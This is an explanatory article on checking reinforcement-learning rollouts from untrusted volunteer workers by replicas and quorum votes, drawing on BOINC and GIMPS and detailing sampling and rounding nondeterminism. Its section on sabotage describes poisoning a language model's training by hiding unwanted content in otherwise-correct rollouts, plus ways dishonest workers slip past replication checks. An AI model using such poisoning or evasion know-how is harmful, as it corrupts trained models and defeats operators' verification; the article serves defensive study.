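# Checking reinforcement learning rollouts by giving the same task to several workers

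## Rollouts from untrusted workers

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks. A program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Producing the attempts takes a lot of computing, so some projects use computers that belong to volunteers or paid strangers, any of which may return a faulty or fake attempt. One way to catch such attempts is to have several computers do the same task independently and accept a result only when enough of them agree, as volunteer computing projects such as BOINC do for scientific calculations.

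### From prompt to reward

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It starts from a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure uses the scores to pick the next token, partly at random. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The scores depend on the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A saved version of the weights is called a checkpoint.

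A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, with everything training needs from it: the prompt, the tokens (or the actions, if the model operates tools) and the reward, which is a number that grades the finished attempt. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming problems whose answers a program could check. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, and code had to pass all its tests to score 1. They then subtracted 0.0003 for every token by which the answer missed a target length stated in the prompt, so an answer 1,000 tokens too long lost 0.3.

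A reward of 1 means little on its own, since the problem may have been easy. The usual method today, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, therefore has the model attempt the same prompt several times and scores each attempt against the group. If attempt *i* has reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, and the group's rewards have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the attempt's score, its "advantage", is

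*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − *μ*) / *σ*.

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are right. Ignoring the length penalty, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of right attempts more probable and the tokens of wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these scores. If one wrong attempt arrives with a false reward of 1, the scores of all 16 rollouts change, and so does their influence on training. The falsely rewarded attempt scores +1.48 instead of −0.58, the four right attempts drop to +1.48, and the other eleven wrong attempts fall to −0.67.

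When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. SemiAnalysis notes that this happens when tasks are too easy or too hard for the model. Jaghouar and colleagues requested more rollouts until they had a full batch of useful groups, which required more computation.

### Why rollouts can come from anywhere

Most of the computation in this kind of training goes into generating rollouts. Jaghouar and colleagues used roughly four times as much computation on rollouts as on updating the weights. At the largest scale, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a run that used 10,500 graphics processors (GPUs) for four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts.

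Generating rollouts is also easy to split among machines. Each attempt is independent of the others, so the machines don't need to be connected to each other, and each sends back little more than text. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *ECHO-2* that where a rollout came from makes no difference to training, and they argue for generating rollouts on cheap, scattered machines instead of the expensive cluster that updates the weights.

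INTELLECT-2, which the company Prime Intellect ran in 2025, is an example of this setup. The trainer, a cluster that the company trusted, updated the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model and sent each new checkpoint to relay servers. The inference workers downloaded it from there. Anyone could contribute a worker. Four consumer RTX 3090 cards were enough, according to the launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*.

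A worker assembled the checkpoint from the downloaded pieces, verified it with a checksum, and queried a central counter to find which training step still lacked rollouts. It then generated attempts, computed their rewards and uploaded the results. Validators, which were also machines the company trusted, checked the uploads before the trainer read them. A worker whose file failed the check was penalised and lost its place in the pool. Each training step used 4,096 rollouts, with 16 attempts at each of 256 prompts.

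Here, the coordinator is the party that hands out the tasks, compares the results and decides what enters training, regardless of which of its machines does each job. A worker is any computer outside the coordinator's control that generates rollouts.

The largest transfers go from the trainer to the workers. In INTELLECT-2, a checkpoint was 62 GB and took 14 minutes on average to reach all the workers. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) later showed in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of the weights do not change from one update to the next at the precision workers use to run the model. Sending only the changed weights cut the average transfer for a model of 7 billion parameters from 14 GB to 108 MB on a network of anonymous volunteers.

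That network, grail, has the same layout as INTELLECT-2 but also pays workers regularly. Templar Research's *grail-v0* reports that workers' pay depends on how many valid rollouts they deliver in each window of about six minutes. One GPU running the standard software produced about 128 per window, while the most productive participant delivered more than 7,000.

Separating the trainer from the workers does not by itself create a problem of trust. JetBrains-style in-house training uses the same separation:

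 in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a small group of nodes updates the weights and a larger group generates rollouts, all inside one cluster. The software company Cognition spreads its training over several data centers, according to the conference session CoreWeave's *Training Cognition SWE-1.7* (2026). There, the operator knows whose machines it is using. An open network gives up that knowledge in exchange for cheaper computing.

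### What can be wrong with a rollout

A false rollout can take any of these forms:

- A smaller or compressed model produced the text. Compression here means storing each weight in fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run and changes its output somewhat.
- The right model produced the text, but from an older checkpoint than the worker reports.
- No model produced the text as it stands. The worker may return a stored answer, cut an attempt short, or alter part of it.
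- The text is genuine and the reward is wrong.
- The text is poison, composed to earn a high reward while teaching the model something its trainers do not want.

Nearly all distributed training uses rollouts that are slightly out of date, because workers carry on with the previous checkpoint while a new one is being sent to them. Jaghouar and colleagues found no loss in a small test model when rollouts lagged by up to four steps. Song and colleagues found that a lag of 6 did no harm and that training broke down at 11. But Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, report successful learning at a lag of 64 once the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them compute the same numbers. So the coordinator chooses how old a rollout may be, and a worker using an old checkpoint is dishonest only if it misreports the rollout's age. To compare two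 workers' results, the coordinator must also make sure that both used the same checkpoint.

Workers often compute the rewards themselves, so they can alter them. The validators in INTELLECT-2 rejected rewards outside a permitted range, but a worker could report a 1 instead of a 0 and stay within it. Validators on grail recompute the reward for the rollouts they sample, which is simple enough when the task is a mathematics problem with a known answer.

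A worker can also honestly generate rollouts for the wrong prompts. If operators could choose their own prompts, they might pick easy ones or ones they had already answered. INTELLECT-2 therefore derived each worker's prompts from its address, the training step and the number of files it had already submitted. Validators repeated the calculation to check that the prompts matched.

### Faults, shortcuts and sabotage

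The same false rollout can have quite different causes, and a check that works against one cause may fail against another.

Honest faults are common even among professional operators. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of companies serving the model Kimi K2, in which some reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version on coarse measures of how the model called tools. It also describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks, in which the most likely tokens were kept from being chosen and Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English prompts. Scoring can fail too. The Mellum2 system gives zero to an answer it cannot score but tries again if the scoring service breaks down, so that a network fault does not count as a wrong answer. A second worker will usually expose a fault confined to one machine, but not a bug in software that both workers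 run.

Effort-saving cheating has a financial motive. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes it in the commercial market for model output, where a provider can substitute a cheaper model, a heavily compressed one or an older version and keep the difference. On grail, where income depends on the number of rollouts, Templar Research found early on that participants could pass off text from a smaller model as the work of the right one, or tamper with the opening of an answer. Because the operator wants profit, checking a random fraction of a worker's results can be enough if the penalty for a failed check outweighs what the shortcut saves. Comparing workers may miss this kind of cheating, because two operators who choose the same compressed model may return the same text without any contact.

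Sabotage is harder to deter because a saboteur wants to change the trained model, and may willingly pay for the computing and forfeit any earnings. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed experimentally that a minority of participants can teach a model unwanted content by placing it in answers that are otherwise correct, because GRPO applies one score to every token of an attempt. Checking the final answer therefore doesn't prevent sabotage, and neither does a penalty that arrives after the trainer has used the rollout. Grail's trainer uses rollouts from workers with a good record while the validators are still checking them, so a false batch can influence one window of training. Templar Research saw no instability from this in its experiments. This is some reassurance about faults and shortcuts, but a model can train smoothly and still learn what a saboteur put in the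 data.

A saboteur can also run several workers that all return the same false rollout, which threatens any method that relies on agreement between workers.

### Ways of checking

A coordinator can also check a rollout without repeating the task. The worker can supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the stated computation, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model of 7 billion parameters. The worker can instead use secure hardware, in which a protected processor signs a record of the program it ran, but the coordinator then has to trust the manufacturer and the protection. The coordinator or a validator it trusts can also run the finished rollout through its own copy of the model and look for discrepancies, as INTELLECT-2 and grail do.

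Giving the same task to several workers requires no proof system or special processor, and the coordinator does not have to run the model itself. If workers that had no chance to copy from one another return the same long text, the most likely explanation is that each of them did the work. However, this check can reject honest workers, which sometimes produce different text from the same prompt and checkpoint, and it can accept dishonest workers that arrange to return the same text.

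## Replicas and quorums in volunteer computing

Scientists were using strangers' computers for large calculations long before anyone used them to train language models, and they soon had to deal with false results. Most of their projects run on BOINC, free software that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing in 2002. A volunteer installs a program that fetches jobs from a project's server, runs them in the background and sends back the output. In *BOINC*, Anderson (2018) counted about 700,000 devices in some 30 projects. The projects don't know who owns these machines, and a result may be wrong because a processor is faulty or the owner tampered with the program.

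Some results can be checked without a second computer. In a physical simulation, for example, the server can check whether the total energy is the same at the end as at the start. BOINC's documentation page *Job replication* suggests running each job only once if the project has a check like this that catches wrong results with high probability. Otherwise, the server gives the same job to more than one computer.

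A replica is one of several copies of the same task that the coordinator gives to different workers. The agreement rule decides whether two results count as the same, and the quorum is the number of agreeing replicas the coordinator requires before it accepts a result. In BOINC, the project's server is the coordinator, and each project can supply its own agreement rule as a program called a validator. BOINC's min_quorum setting differs slightly from the quorum defined here, because it is the number of finished replicas the server waits for before it compares them. If min_quorum is 3 and the server accepts a majority, two matching results are enough, so the quorum is 2.

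### From two copies to an accepted result

In BOINC's basic scheme, validation goes as follows:

1. The server creates two replicas of a job and sends them to two unrelated computers, each with a deadline.
2. If a replica crashes or misses its deadline, the server creates another.
3. When two results are back, the validator compares them. If they agree, the server accepts one of them as the job's result, which BOINC calls the canonical result.
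4. If they disagree, the server sends a third replica to another computer and the validator compares again. This continues until enough results agree or the job reaches a limit on the number of replicas, at which point it fails.
5. Volunteers receive credit, a score that projects publish in rankings, only for results that agree with the canonical one.

Because of the last step, an invented result earns no credit unless another computer returns the same one. The same rule applies to late results. In an example in BOINC's *JobReplication*, an older page of the documentation, the server sends out three replicas at the start although two are enough. The first two results agree, so the server accepts one of them without waiting for the third. When the third arrives, the validator compares it with the accepted result only to decide whether its owner gets credit. The spare replica uses extra computing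 but saves time if another gets lost. In a second example, one of the first two results never comes back, and the third takes its place.

Many BOINC projects can wait for results, and Anderson suggests deadlines of a few weeks for jobs that are not urgent. Rollouts become more outdated with each new checkpoint, so a reinforcement learning coordinator has more reason to send spare replicas at the start.

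BOINC limits how many replicas of a job can crash, since some jobs crash the program on every machine. It separately limits how many can finish without producing an accepted result. Anderson explains this second limit as protection against jobs with nondeterministic results, where the same program can return a different answer each time it runs. Without the limit, the server could keep creating replicas of such a job indefinitely. On the forum of LODA, a BOINC project whose machines search at random, a participant learned that the two copies of each task did different work. The participant asked how the server could validate one against the other, and advised against sending second copies. A language model that picks its tokens partly at random has the same problem, unless all workers make the same random draws.

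The two computers must also be unrelated, but a server ensures this only if someone configures it to. In 2012, LHC@home, a volunteer project hosted by the physics laboratory CERN, sent one volunteer's machine both replicas of each of three jobs. Haselgrove (2012), in *New work, but a configuration problem*, suspected that the project had not set the limit of one replica of each job per user, and remarked that the mistake "rather makes a mockery of validation". The limit applies to each user account, so a person with several accounts can still receive both replicas.

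### Majority voting and the first m matches

A coordinator can count the votes in two ways. Under majority voting, it collects 2*m* − 1 results and accepts the answer that at least *m* of them share. Under *m*-first voting, it accepts an answer as soon as *m* results match. With *m* = 2, majority voting always uses three replicas, while *m*-first voting uses a third only if the first two disagree.

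Sarmenta (2001), in *Volunteer Computing*, found that both rules accept the same share of wrong results if all wrong results for a job are identical. There are then only two possible answers, and once one has *m* votes, the other can get at most *m* − 1 of the 2*m* − 1, so the remaining replicas cannot change the outcome. *M*-first voting therefore saves computing without reducing accuracy. Budati, Chandra and Weissman, in *RIDGE*, describe both rules as common in BOINC projects. By default, their own BOINC-based system adds replicas one at a time when the first comparison fails.

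The rules can lead to different decisions once there are more than two answers. Suppose four results are back, and two match each other while the other two match nothing. Two-first voting accepts the pair, but a strict majority would need three of the four. BOINC's documentation has described both policies. In Anderson's account and an earlier version of BOINC's *Job replication*, the server looks for a strict majority, whereas the March 2026 version treats a result as valid when two computers agree.

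Two-first voting, which accepts the first result that two computers agree on, suits programs for which honest computers nearly always agree. It is risky when honest results often differ, because two matching wrong results are accepted no matter how many honest results have failed to match each other. Requiring a strict majority prevents this, but the job may then reach its limit without an accepted result.

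### When honest results differ slightly

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, and not all processors and mathematical libraries do this the same way. Two machines can therefore run the same program correctly and return slightly different numbers.

A project can sometimes eliminate the differences. Anderson cites work by McIntosh and colleagues, who got bit-identical results from Fortran programs on all the major platforms by carefully choosing compilers, compiler settings and libraries. According to BOINC's documentation, this is difficult and generally slows the program down. BOINC therefore supports three other approaches.

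A project can write a validator that treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance. This works for numerically stable programs, in which a small difference early on leads to a small difference at the end. It fails for most physical simulations, where a rounding difference can grow until two correct runs have little in common. Gaspode the UnDressed (2004), in *@Markku*, a discussion among LHC@home volunteers, explains this problem for the project's simulation program, which often performs around 10<sup>14</sup> operations per job. When correct results vary widely, a tolerance wide enough to accept them would also accept many faulty ones.

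Even in a stable program, two results can each be within the tolerance of a third but not of each other. A reply in *Belated validation*, a thread on the forum of Einstein@Home, a project that searches for pulsars and gravitational waves, gives an example with a tolerance of 0.1. The first two computers return 6.4 and 6.51, which are too far apart. The third returns 6.45, which is close enough to both, so the server accepts 6.45 and gives all three volunteers credit. If the third computer had returned 6.36, the server would have matched it with 6.4 and rejected 6.51. Whether an honest worker passes can therefore depend on which other workers received the same task.

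For unstable programs, BOINC offers homogeneous redundancy, in which a project divides computers into classes whose members return identical results. Once the server has sent the first replica to a machine, it sends the others only to machines of the same class, so the validator can require results to match bit for bit. According to BOINC's *Homogeneous Redundancy*, the software includes a coarse division into about 15 classes, by operating system and processor type, and a finer one into about 80. A project can start with the fine division and merge classes whose results match, or start with a coarse one and split it where validation fails. The volunteer platform World Community Grid found compiler settings that made its programs return identical results on all processor types under Linux, so it could use the coarse division.

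This method fails when the classes are wrong. According to BOINC's own page, its list of processors is out of date, and two honest machines in a badly drawn class will disagree. The method can also delay work, because each job has to wait for another machine of the same class. A volunteer in the 2004 discussion recalled that at Predictor, another BOINC project, machines running certain versions of Linux downloaded up to 50 jobs a day and returned errors within seconds. The server had already marked those jobs as Linux jobs, so eventually no one else received any work. BOINC now normally releases a job from its class if its only replica fails, and it can reserve part of the job queue for each class.

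Homogeneous redundancy sorts machines by processor and operating system, so it can't prevent one replica from running on a graphics processor and another on a CPU. BOINC's third option, homogeneous app version, requires all replicas of a job to use the same build of the program, such as the Windows build for Nvidia graphics processors. A project can combine it with homogeneous redundancy. BOINC's *Homogeneous App Version* advises projects to use this option only if they are sure every build is correct, since comparing replicas no longer checks one build against another.

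Einstein@Home volunteers worried about this kind of error when some of them began to run a modified version of the project's program. In *No consensus yet => random result*, a discussion that Ananas started, another participant pointed out that if the modification were faulty and two of the three machines on a job were running it, the server would accept their matching wrong results and reject the only correct one. The volunteers did not intend to cheat, but a coordinator with only their results could not have distinguished them from a group that did.

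Making the workers more alike therefore helps honest results match, but a match is then weaker evidence that the result is correct, because similar machines running the same program are more likely to make the same mistake.

### How often a wrong result passes

Consider two replicas with a third as tie-breaker. Let *f* be the probability that a replica comes back wrong, and suppose the worst case, in which all wrong results for a job are identical. A wrong result can then win in two ways:

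- The first two replicas are both wrong. This has probability *f*<sup>2</sup>.
- One of the first two is right and the other wrong, which has probability 2*f*(1 − *f*), and the third is wrong as well. Together this has probability 2*f*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *f*).

The probability that the coordinator accepts a wrong result is the sum,

*f*<sup>2</sup> + 2*f*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *f*) = *f*<sup>2</sup>(3 − 2*f*).

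| Replicas that are wrong (*f*) | Jobs that need a third replica | Accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 32% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a group of dishonest workers always returns the same wrong answer, *f* is the group's share of all workers. If its members cheat on only a quarter of their tasks, *f* is a quarter of that share. For small *f*, the rate of accepted errors is close to 3*f*<sup>2</sup>, so halving the share of wrong replicas cuts accepted errors to about a quarter. The vote therefore works much better when wrong results are rare to begin with.

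Sarmenta gives the formula for any quorum *m*, with at most 2*m* − 1 replicas:

ε = Σ<sub>*j*=*m*</sub><sup>2*m*−1</sup> C(2*m*−1, *j*) *f*<sup>*j*</sup>(1 − *f*)<sup>2*m*−1−*j*</sup>,

where C(2*m*−1, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* replicas out of 2*m* − 1. At *f* = 5%, raising the quorum from two to three lowers the accepted errors from 0.7% to 0.12%. At *f* = 20% it only lowers them from 10% to 6%, and even a quorum of six leaves more than 1%.

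Ananas proposed raising the quorum only for jobs whose first two results disagree. With a single tie-breaker, a fraction *f* of these jobs end with the wrong result. If the coordinator instead requires three matching results out of five after a disagreement, the overall error at *f* = 5% falls from 0.7% to about 0.3%. More than nine jobs in ten still need only two replicas. Most of the remaining errors come from jobs whose first two replicas were both wrong, because matching results don't trigger a tie-breaker.

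Wrong results that arise independently seldom match. If two wrong results for the same job match with probability *c*, the chance that a matching wrong pair forms a majority among three replicas is roughly 3*f*<sup>2</sup>*c*. With *f* = 20% and *c* = 1 in 1,000, that is about 0.01%, compared with 10% when all wrong results are identical. The coordinator will need more replicas, because two different wrong results and one right one do not form a majority, but it will very rarely accept an error.

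Kondo, Araujo and colleagues (2006), in *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids*, measured how often volunteers' machines return wrong results. They ran a BOINC application on several thousand machines for three months and analysed about 600 that had each contributed more than a week of computing. On average, 0.2% of a machine's results were wrong, and about 35% of the machines returned at least one wrong result. At that average rate, the formula gives about 12 accepted errors per million jobs. Only 1.4% of pairs of machines erred in the same ten-minute period more often than chance would predict, which the researchers attributed to small samples.

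These measurements support treating ordinary faults as rare and independent. But Kondo and colleagues detected errors by checking whether each output had the right format and possible values, so they would have missed a plausible wrong number. They also couldn't tell a fault from a forgery, and they measured only one application. In Einstein@Home's *Quorum of one?*, a staff member reports that a search which relied heavily on graphics processors had 20 times as many invalid results as the project's other searches. The project's scientists had at least twice voted against accepting unchecked results from computers with a good record, a policy called adaptive replication. Language models also run on graphics processors, so the figure of 0.2% may be too low for rollouts.

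The formula assumes that the coordinator assigns replicas at random and that errors are independent. Random assignment makes it unlikely that two cheats will receive the same task, but a cheat that can choose its tasks, or obtain both replicas of one task, can get around this. Errors are not independent if all the workers run software with the same bug. If 1% of jobs trigger that bug, at least 1% of accepted results will be wrong however many replicas the coordinator orders. This is more than 30 times the 0.03% that the table gives for independent errors at the same rate.

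Voting also requires most workers to be honest. At *f* = 60%, the vote accepts wrong results 65% of the time, which is worse than using a single worker. With homogeneous redundancy, most workers in every class must be honest, and a small class can have a dishonest majority even if the network as a whole does not.

Lastly, each task must have one right answer. If honest workers can return different answers, the coordinator will reject some honest work, and the formula will no longer describe the votes.

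### Answers a worker can guess

A worker can also return the right answer without doing the work. Anderson's example is testing whether numbers are prime. If nearly all the candidates are not prime, a cheat can report "not prime" every time, agree with the honest workers on nearly every job, and receive credit for it. More replicas do not help, because the answers match. If a fifth of the workers cheat like this, the vote will reject about 10% of the rare primes that the project exists to find.

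To remedy this, Anderson describes adding output that depends on the calculation's intermediate results. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, or GIMPS, which looks for primes of the form 2<sup>*p*</sup> − 1, used this method for years. Its test is a long chain of calculations that ends in zero if the number is prime and in some other value if it is not. According to *Double check*, a page of an online reference on prime numbers, volunteers also report the last digits of that value, which they call the residue. The project treats a number as verified only when a second run produces the same residue.

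The GIMPS database contains one such match for *p* = 64,037,167. One volunteer ran the test in 2014 with a Windows program, and another ran it in 2025 with a different program on Linux. Both reported the residue 16FE0F05769DBAA7. A residue of 16 hexadecimal digits has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible values, so a worker that skipped the calculation would have almost no chance of guessing the right one. A bug in one program is also unlikely to explain the result, because the other program gave the same residue. GIMPS can compare different programs because the correct residue is an exact whole number, unaffected by rounding. The project has since adopted a proof that it can verify more than 100 times faster than a second run, which makes double-checking unnecessary.

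A worker searching for a secret key can also skip the work and report that its part of the range does not contain the key, because nearly every honest worker reports the same result. Sarmenta's remedy requires workers to save the state of the calculation at set points and submit these records with the answer. The coordinator then recomputes a random selection of them.

A pass-or-fail reward is as easy to guess as the answer "composite" in a primality test. Suppose a model solves a problem in 25% of its attempts and the coordinator compares only the rewards that two workers report. A worker that generates nothing and always reports 0 will agree with an honest worker 75% of the time. Two honest workers that make different random draws will both succeed in 6.25% of cases and both fail in 56.25%, so they will agree only 62.5% of the time, and the cheat will pass more often than an honest worker.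 If the honest workers make the same random draws and return identical rollouts, they will always agree, but the cheat will still pass 75% of the time.

Comparing rewards also doesn't check the text, which is what the model learns from. Two workers can both report a reward of 1 for quite different answers, even if one answer is poisoned. When a program can score the text, the coordinator can recompute the reward, as grail's validators do, and has little need for workers to vote on it.

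The replicas therefore have to agree on the tokens, which serve the same purpose as the intermediate results in a prime test. A worker can guess a reward, but not several thousand tokens. But each token depends on all the earlier ones, so if two honest workers differ in a single token, everything they generate after it may differ too, as in an unstable simulation.

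## Why honest workers return different rollouts

Two workers can run the same checkpoint on the same prompt, follow every instruction, and still return different text. They may have drawn different random numbers when choosing tokens. The task's environment, such as a website or a set of software tests, may have responded differently to each. Or their processors may have rounded the same calculation differently. A shared seed removes the difference in random numbers, and the coordinator can control the environment if it is a simulation. Rounding is the hardest to control, because it depends on a worker's hardware and even on how busy the worker is.

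### Random choice of tokens

A model's raw score for a token is its logit. The sampling software converts logits into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, *T*. If token *i* has the logit *ℓ<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*ℓ<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*ℓ<sub>j</sub>*/*T*).

Suppose the next token can only be "so", "then" or "hence", with logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 54.7%, 33.1% and 12.2%. The probability of "so" rises to 70.5% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 44.4% at a temperature of 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Reinforcement learning needs a temperature above 0 because GRPO learns from the differences between several attempts at the same prompt.

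Most modern programs for running language models, including the widely used vLLM, make the random choice by Gumbel-max sampling. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the software adds random noise to every logit and takes the token with the highest total:

1. For each token, draw a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and convert it to *g* = −ln(−ln *u*), which is called Gumbel noise.
2. Add *T* × *g* to the token's logit.
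3. Choose the token with the highest total.

This method chooses each token with probability exactly *p<sub>i</sub>*. In the example below, two workers have the same logits and a temperature of 1. Worker A draws 0.30, 0.80 and 0.55, and worker B draws 0.60, 0.40 and 0.70.

| Token | Logit | A's noise | A's total | B's noise | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 2.0 | −0.19 | 1.81 | 0.67 | **2.67** |
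| "then" | 1.5 | 1.50 | **3.00** | 0.09 | 1.59 |
| "hence" | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.53 |

Worker A can write "then" and worker B "so" even though both followed the procedure correctly, because each adds different random noise to its logits when it samples a word. Computers normally produce random numbers with a formula that starts from a seed, so if the coordinator gives both workers the same sampling seed, they add the same noise and both write "then". They keep agreeing as long as their logits are the same.

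Replicas of an attempt can share a seed while the attempts in a GRPO group still differ. The coordinator can assign a different seed to each of the 16 attempts at a prompt and send that seed to every worker replicating the attempt. The coordinator should choose the seeds itself, because a worker free to choose could try many and submit only the attempts that earned a high reward.

The workers must also turn the seed into a token in the same way. The Hugging Face software uses a different method. It lays the tokens' probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draws one random number, and picks the token whose interval contains that number. A draw of 0.30 gives "so" under this method, but worker A got "then" from three draws, the first of which was also 0.30. Even a single program may not repeat its draws. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*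 (2025), the standard sampling function in the PyTorch library is not repeatable when a server handles several requests together. SGLang, another program for running language models, now has a replacement that computes the noise directly from the seed, so the same logits and seed always produce the same token.

Karvonen and colleagues measured how often two copies of a model choose the same token at temperature 1 when both have the same preceding text. With different seeds, the choices matched at 76–85% of positions, depending on the model. Matches are this common because many tokens, such as the second half of a word, are almost certain. But at 80% per token, two workers have about one chance in five billion of producing the same 100 tokens. With a shared seed, the match rate rose to about 99% for two models of 8 billion parameters, whichever type of GPU generated the text. For a model of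 30 billion parameters, it ranged from 95% to nearly 100%, depending on how closely the hardware and software matched. Rounding caused the remaining mismatches.

### The task's environment

If the model only answers a question, the prompt is its entire input. An agent that uses tools also receives web pages, error messages and test results as it works, and these become part of the text from which the model predicts its next token. Two replicas can match only if their tools return the same results.

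An environment seed can fix the random events in a simulated environment. *CostBench* (2025), a test of how well models plan tool use, sets a random price for each tool by hashing a global seed together with the query and the tool's name. The price therefore doesn't depend on which other tools the agent has already used, whereas it might if the program drew random numbers in sequence.

The simulated clock must also depend on the seed. In *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulator for training agents to defend computer networks, log timestamps start from a time set by the seed and never use the machine's own clock. Its developers test that observations and rewards repeat bit for bit. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) simulates ten websites and generates their user profiles, catalogues and messages from a seed. The same action on the same page always leads to the same next page.

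Honest workers can still return different rollouts when they use the same seed. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) trains agents in a simulated online shop and on simulated household tasks, and fixes the environment seed in both. It does not claim bit-for-bit repeatability, because parts of the environment run asynchronously and the model's calculations run on several processors.

Real software is harder still. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes three reasons why tests of the same program can give different results:

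- The result depends on timing, on the order in which the tests run, or on a random seed that nobody fixed.
- The test uses the network, where a package or an outside service may have changed.
- Several threads or file operations run at once and finish in a different order.

The researchers reran the tests three times and discarded 166 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks, because the results were inconsistent. Most of these tests depended on the order in which a program went through an unordered set, on randomised hashing, or on the computer's time zone. The researchers also replaced the live package index with a frozen copy. A few tests still varied with the order in which the file system listed files. Three reruns can easily miss a rare fault, because a test that fails 5% of the time will pass all three about 86% of the time.

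The prompt can also change unintentionally. Before a model reads a question, software inserts it into a template that marks the speakers and often adds standing instructions. The template for Llama 3.2, a family of open models from Meta, includes a date. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that when their tests ran past midnight, the changed date alone made the output diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts. They then used the same date in all their experiments. On an open network, workers in different time zones could have different dates in their prompts at any hour.

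Templates also differ between operators. Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B and found that two used an older template with different standing instructions, which probably explained much of the difference in their output. A coordinator can avoid both problems by sending the formatted prompt as tokens, so workers don't format it themselves.

### Rounding and the order of addition

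Two workers with identical input tokens and the same seed can still compute slightly different logits, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions.

A computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.4, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds up to 101. Addition with rounding is therefore not associative, meaning that (*a* + *b*) + *c* need not equal *a* + (*b* + *c*).

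Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps roughly two or three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 and 1.0 first gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, both orders give the same total for these numbers, but the order can still change the total for other numbers.

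A model's logits come from a long series of matrix multiplications, and each entry in a product is a sum of many terms. A GPU may divide such a sum among its cores and then combine the partial sums. Yuan and colleagues say the order of addition varies because the cores' work can be scheduled differently from run to run. A test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, casts doubt on this explanation. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU and got identical bits every time. It argues that the order is normally fixed for a given calculation, but that the calculation changes with the number of requests the server is processing.

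Cankaya (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, using unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face software. Results were bit-for-bit identical when the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs were all the same, except for some models with weights compressed to integers. For those models, the software did add partial sums in the order they arrived. Cooper and colleagues ran one such routine 50 times on each of 18 combinations of GPU and matrix shape, and got 50 different results for 15 of the combinations. These routines are now rare in the software that runs language models, so most rounding differences between honest workers have causes that a coordinator could identify.

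**Batch size.** A server usually processes several requests together to make better use of the GPU. The number of requests in the batch can determine how the software divides up each sum. Standard software lacks batch invariance, which means that a request's result can depend on how many others share its batch. A worker's results can therefore change with its workload. Cankaya found that only the number of other requests mattered, not their text. Karvonen and colleagues warn of a possible exception in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. Requests can compete for those parts, so the text of one might affect the result of another.

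**GPU type.** The circuits that multiply matrices differ between GPU generations. Nvidia's A100, for example, adds eight products at a time, and other generations group them differently. Cankaya found no differences between individual cards of the same model, even when two cloud companies hosted them.

**Kernel choice.** A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU. Software libraries contain many kernels for the same operation, and some software times several and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on three Nvidia GPUs, an A100, an L40S and an H100. The search selected the same configuration on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes, and repeating it on the A100 changed the choice for one shape. Different configurations don't always produce different numbers; with the other causes of difference removed, the separate choices led to different results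 for 2 of the 9 shapes.

**Parallel layout.** Operators can divide a model's matrices among several GPUs, which must then add their partial sums. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two. Giving each GPU a set of whole layers avoids this problem, because the GPUs only pass results along. Cankaya confirmed this by running one model on one, two and four A100s.

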